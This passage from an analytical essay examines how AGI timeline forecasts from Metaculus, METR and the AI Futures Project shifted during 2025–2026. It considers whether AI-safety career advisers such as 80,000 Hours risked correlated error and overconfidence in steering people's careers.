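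Transformer also made the case for a close community. AI safety researchers worked almost alone for nearly a decade, so it isn't surprising that they know one another, and knowing one another lets them share information quickly. Hobbhahn pointed out that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then the most advanced models have changed. This is a good defence if AGI is near, but it also means that the field's forecast helps justify habits that protect the forecast from outside criticism.

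Employers have their own reason to prefer people with context. Beard says these organisations work on problems many people haven't recognised yet, so they need staff who care about those problems and can think about them carefully. This justifies testing whether a candidate understands the mission, but not whether she expects AGI by a particular date. Beard doesn't ask candidates to agree either, and tells them that thoughtful disagreement can help them.

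The experts BlueDot interviewed proposed opposite strategies, which is some evidence against groupthink. But people can disagree completely about who should control AGI and still all expect it soon, so their disagreement is less reassuring about timelines than about policy.

### One error and many careers

Suppose 1,000 people each choose a career plan to fit a forecast, and any forecast has a 30% chance of being badly wrong. If everyone used a separate forecast, about 300 people would end up with the wrong plan, and the number would almost never exceed 350. If everyone used the same forecast, there would be a 30% chance that all 1,000 had the wrong plan and a 70% chance that nobody did.

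Each person faces a 30% risk whether or not she shares a forecast with others, so she has no personal reason to avoid sharing one. A shared forecast is a concern for the field, however, because the first hundred people preparing for a given scenario usually add more than the tenth hundred. For a similar reason, Ord recommends that different people prepare for different AGI dates.

Real advice falls between these extremes. Todd, Kidd and Beard all tell people at different stages to plan for different dates, so even if they shared one forecast, they wouldn't give everyone the same advice. But many published forecasts share sources. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that measure is misleading, a newcomer can hear the same error from a podcast, a course and an adviser, and mistake it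 for three separate pieces of evidence.

Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours podcast host, gives several reasons for caution about METR's measure in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* METR's tasks are clearly specified problems in software, security and machine learning, which are probably what AI does best. The people METR hires for comparison have never seen the code before, and someone who worked with it every day might finish in a tenth of the time. By mid-2026 the best models had also reached the top of METR's scale, so it could no longer measure them well.

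In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tried to depend less on METR by adding two other ways of forecasting when AI will take over coding. One uses how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

However, the three methods are less independent than they look, so they should count as less than three pieces of evidence. The team based much of its estimate of the speed-up on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and used Anthropic's sales to estimate revenue growth. Kokotajlo partly deferred to two other researchers, one of them his co-author Eli Lifland, on how fast the speed-up was growing. To its credit, the team also acknowledged that it might have subconsciously chosen inputs that favoured its existing views, though it had tried not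 to look at the results first.

### Forecasts from 2025 to late 2026

Forecasts moved both earlier and later during this period. Metaculus has one question about the first "general AI system", with the unusual test that includes a model car, and another about a "weakly general" system, which has easier criteria. The table shows the median answer to each question on the dates for which figures are available.

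| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The August 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the June 2026 figures come from Metaculus' list of questions. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later. It then moved almost a year earlier in three months, while the forecast date for general AI moved about two years earlier.

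Forecasts still varied widely. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036. They also gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters must have left old answers in place or thought that an existing system would qualify.

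Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier while the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was still moving later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company might still need people for much of its other work, so this date is not a forecast of AGI. Both men also moved their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task about a year and a half earlier.

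They gave several reasons. METR's latest figures showed time horizons growing faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also said that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they can't be compared directly with forecasts that allow for governments or companies slowing it down.

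80,000 Hours covered these reversals in a February 2026 podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* In it, Wiblin (2026) traced the first rush of short forecasts to OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1. Many people hoped that training AI on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would also make it better at messier work, such as organising an event. By late 2025, it largely hadn't.

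Wiblin also reported that more than two-thirds of the improvement in these models came from giving them longer to think. There weren't enough chips to repeat an increase of that size, so he expected progress to slow. He relied mainly on Ord for this argument and called Ord's analysis the best public one he knew of. Another reason for later dates was that the AI Futures Project had corrected its model to account for AI research getting harder over time, which added one to two years.

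In the follow-up, recorded in July and released in August, Wiblin said the first episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. As he was finishing it, programmers were discovering that new AI agents could complete substantial projects alone. Anthropic's revenue then grew much faster than he had expected. He also partly withdrew the argument about thinking time, because Redwood Research had found that using AI for METR's tasks still cost about 3% as much as hiring a person, even as the tasks got longer.

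This was a small example of correlated error. Someone who listened to Wiblin and read Ord in February 2026 might have counted two reasons to expect slower progress when both came largely from one analysis. The example also shows that shared sources can make forecasts too long as easily as too short.

Between January and July, Wiblin's own forecast for when fully automated AI research would begin to look plausible moved about a year earlier, from 2029 or 2030 to 2028. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s, mainly because AI was much worse at open-ended work than at clear tasks. Andon Labs, for example, had put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. This is mild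 evidence, since new cafés run by people often fail too. Wiblin knew of no test that measured whether AI was catching up or falling further behind at open-ended work.

In November 2026 many people shortened their timelines at once after METR staff reported on progress inside Anthropic. Zvi's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why people had needed a METR report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. When so many forecasters wait for one trusted group and then change their views together, the number who changed is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

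These swings were large enough to change career advice. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, four years of preparation in January 2026, when the Metaculus median was November 2033, had to raise someone's yearly output by about 43% to be worthwhile. By late October, when the median was four years away, it had to double it. A good doctorate might raise output by 43% without doubling it. In that case, for a student who applied in January and got her offer in the spring, the doctorate would have stopped being worthwhile during her first term.

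### How certain the advisers were

The charge of overconfidence depends largely on whether advisers said AGI was likely to come soon or only likely enough to act on. 80,000 Hours nearly always made the weaker claim. In its March 2025 announcement, it called AGI by 2030 plausible. That June, 80,000 Hours (2025) told newsletter subscribers that there was "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030". On its strategy page, it calls early AGI "far from guaranteed" and describes its own decision as a bet that might fail.

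80,000 Hours changed that page from "by 2030" to "within the next decade" after January 2026. In a note explaining the change, it wrote that it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but gives more probability to the years from 2030 to 2035. It gives neither period a majority, so its probability for AGI by 2030 must be below 50%. That probability could be 40% or 15%, since either would count as "plausible", and a student deciding whether to start a PhD would want to know which is closer.

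The new wording is also harder to prove wrong than a forecast of AGI by 2030, because "within the next decade" moves forward every year unless someone fixes a starting point. The change made sense when the Metaculus median was in 2033. By late October 2026 the median was back in 2030, so the note may already be more cautious than many of the forecasters 80,000 Hours follows.

Other messages were less careful. BlueDot concluded from o3 that AI progress would not slow down, and said the field needed 100,000 workers by 2030. 80,000 Hours' most popular film told the story of *AI 2027*. Wiblin pointed out that the scenario's authors expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than it appears in the story. Some of the film's millions of viewers probably took the story's dates as a prediction. Overconfidence is a fairer criticism of what a casual audience took away than of what 80,000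 Hours wrote.

So far the record of short-term forecasts favours the advisers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Many readers had accused Todd's March 2025 article of repeating company hype, but he now thinks the abilities he projected in it for the end of 2026 were too modest.

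Todd was judging his own work, but others found similar results. Wiblin cited a study of forecasts made in early 2025 by people who were fairly bullish about AI. On average, they were about right on tests of ability but underestimated the annual revenue of three AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when the true figure was about $30 billion. The *AI 2027* scenario was somewhat too fast. In August 2026, the team behind it estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. These results make the charge of hype less convincing. They don't show that AGI will come by 2030, because an AI system can exceed every forecast on a coding test and still fail at practical work, such as running a café at a profit.

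Wiblin's other defence was that even sceptics' forecasts have shortened. He cited an article by Helen Toner, who observed that sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought human-level AI was decades away but now expect it in about ten years. Wiblin doesn't think ten years is a comfortable time to prepare for such a change. This is a good reason to work on AI, even if the forecast is far off, but a poor reason to skip a doctorate, since a student who has ten years can finish one and still have several years to use it.

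### If progress stalls

In the comments on the 2025 announcement, one reader asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI plateaued at an impressive but not transformative level. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer. She thought slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and said she would still feel good about having shared its uncertain views. Messinger expected that many people in the field would have to admit some embarrassment if AI plateaued, but she didn't want to hide what staff believed to protect their reputation.

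Another reader pointed out that 80,000 Hours would also gain credibility if it turned out to have identified an enormous problem early. This is fair, but the possible gain may not make up for the possible loss. If AGI arrives in 2029, the organisation will have little time to use a better reputation. If progress stalls, people will have decades of work on AI ahead of them, and they may trust the next warning less. Those who left good jobs because of the first warning will also lose more than the organisation that gave it.

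Koehler argues that a bet can be right even if it loses. That holds if readers understood that the advice was a bet. 80,000 Hours said it would warn people who chose a route that depended on fast progress that their choice might not work out, which is the best protection it can offer both them and itself.

As a firmer safeguard, one reader proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to a broader range of causes if, for instance, yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum or AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. They wanted the conditions to be specific and public, so that people working on other causes could see that the change was reversible.

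80,000 Hours has adopted only part of this idea. It planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI or about whether its own work was having an effect. It didn't attach numbers to either, and said its threshold for changing direction would be reasonably high. Without numbers, the staff who chose the strategy will also judge whether the evidence against it is strong enough to justify changing it.

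But good conditions are hard to choose. If 80,000 Hours had promised in March 2025 to reverse course once the Metaculus median for general AI moved more than two years later, it would have had to do so in January 2026. By October, the median was earlier than it had been in March 2025. Benchmarks can mislead too, as METR found when AI became too capable for its tasks to measure well. A rule that required two or three measures to stay low for a couple of years would be less likely to trigger by accident, but slower to correct a real mistake.

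The proposal also assumes that short timelines were the main reason for the change. By the time of its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours had a case for concentrating on AI that would hold even if AGI came in 2035. A useful commitment would therefore have to include the conditions under which AI would become a lower priority than other problems, and a later AGI date alone might not be enough.

### Advice that keeps changing

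A reader of Todd's newsletter raised the opposite complaint, that 80,000 Hours often changes recommendations that people base their careers on. The reader attributed the complaint to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, though Todd didn't remember Patel making it. Todd replied that the best opportunities change as the world does and as advisers learn more. He thought 80,000 Hours had been too slow to recommend work on AI more strongly after ChatGPT came out.

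The record partly supports him. 80,000 Hours has put AI first since 2016, and its page on technical research has hardly changed since 2023. But the urgency of its advice has changed, and so has the amount it covers other topics.

Todd's reply works less well for advice about timing, because someone who has left a doctorate can't easily return to it when the advice changes. If forecasts can move by two years in three months, an adviser who passes on each change will send some people into long courses and others out of them for reasons that may not hold by the next update. Advisers would do better to treat small changes as noise and give more weight to facts about a person that change slowly, such as her savings, her skills and how much a degree would improve her work.

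Zvi suggests that any plan is bad if it assumes more time than there would be if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it depends on that arrival and has no fallback. Few career plans can fully avoid the first problem, and a student entering university certainly can't. Most people can avoid the second. An engineer who takes a one-year fellowship, for example, can keep enough savings to return to her old field. Someone who spends everything on a six-month job search because she expects AGI in 2027 has no such fallback.
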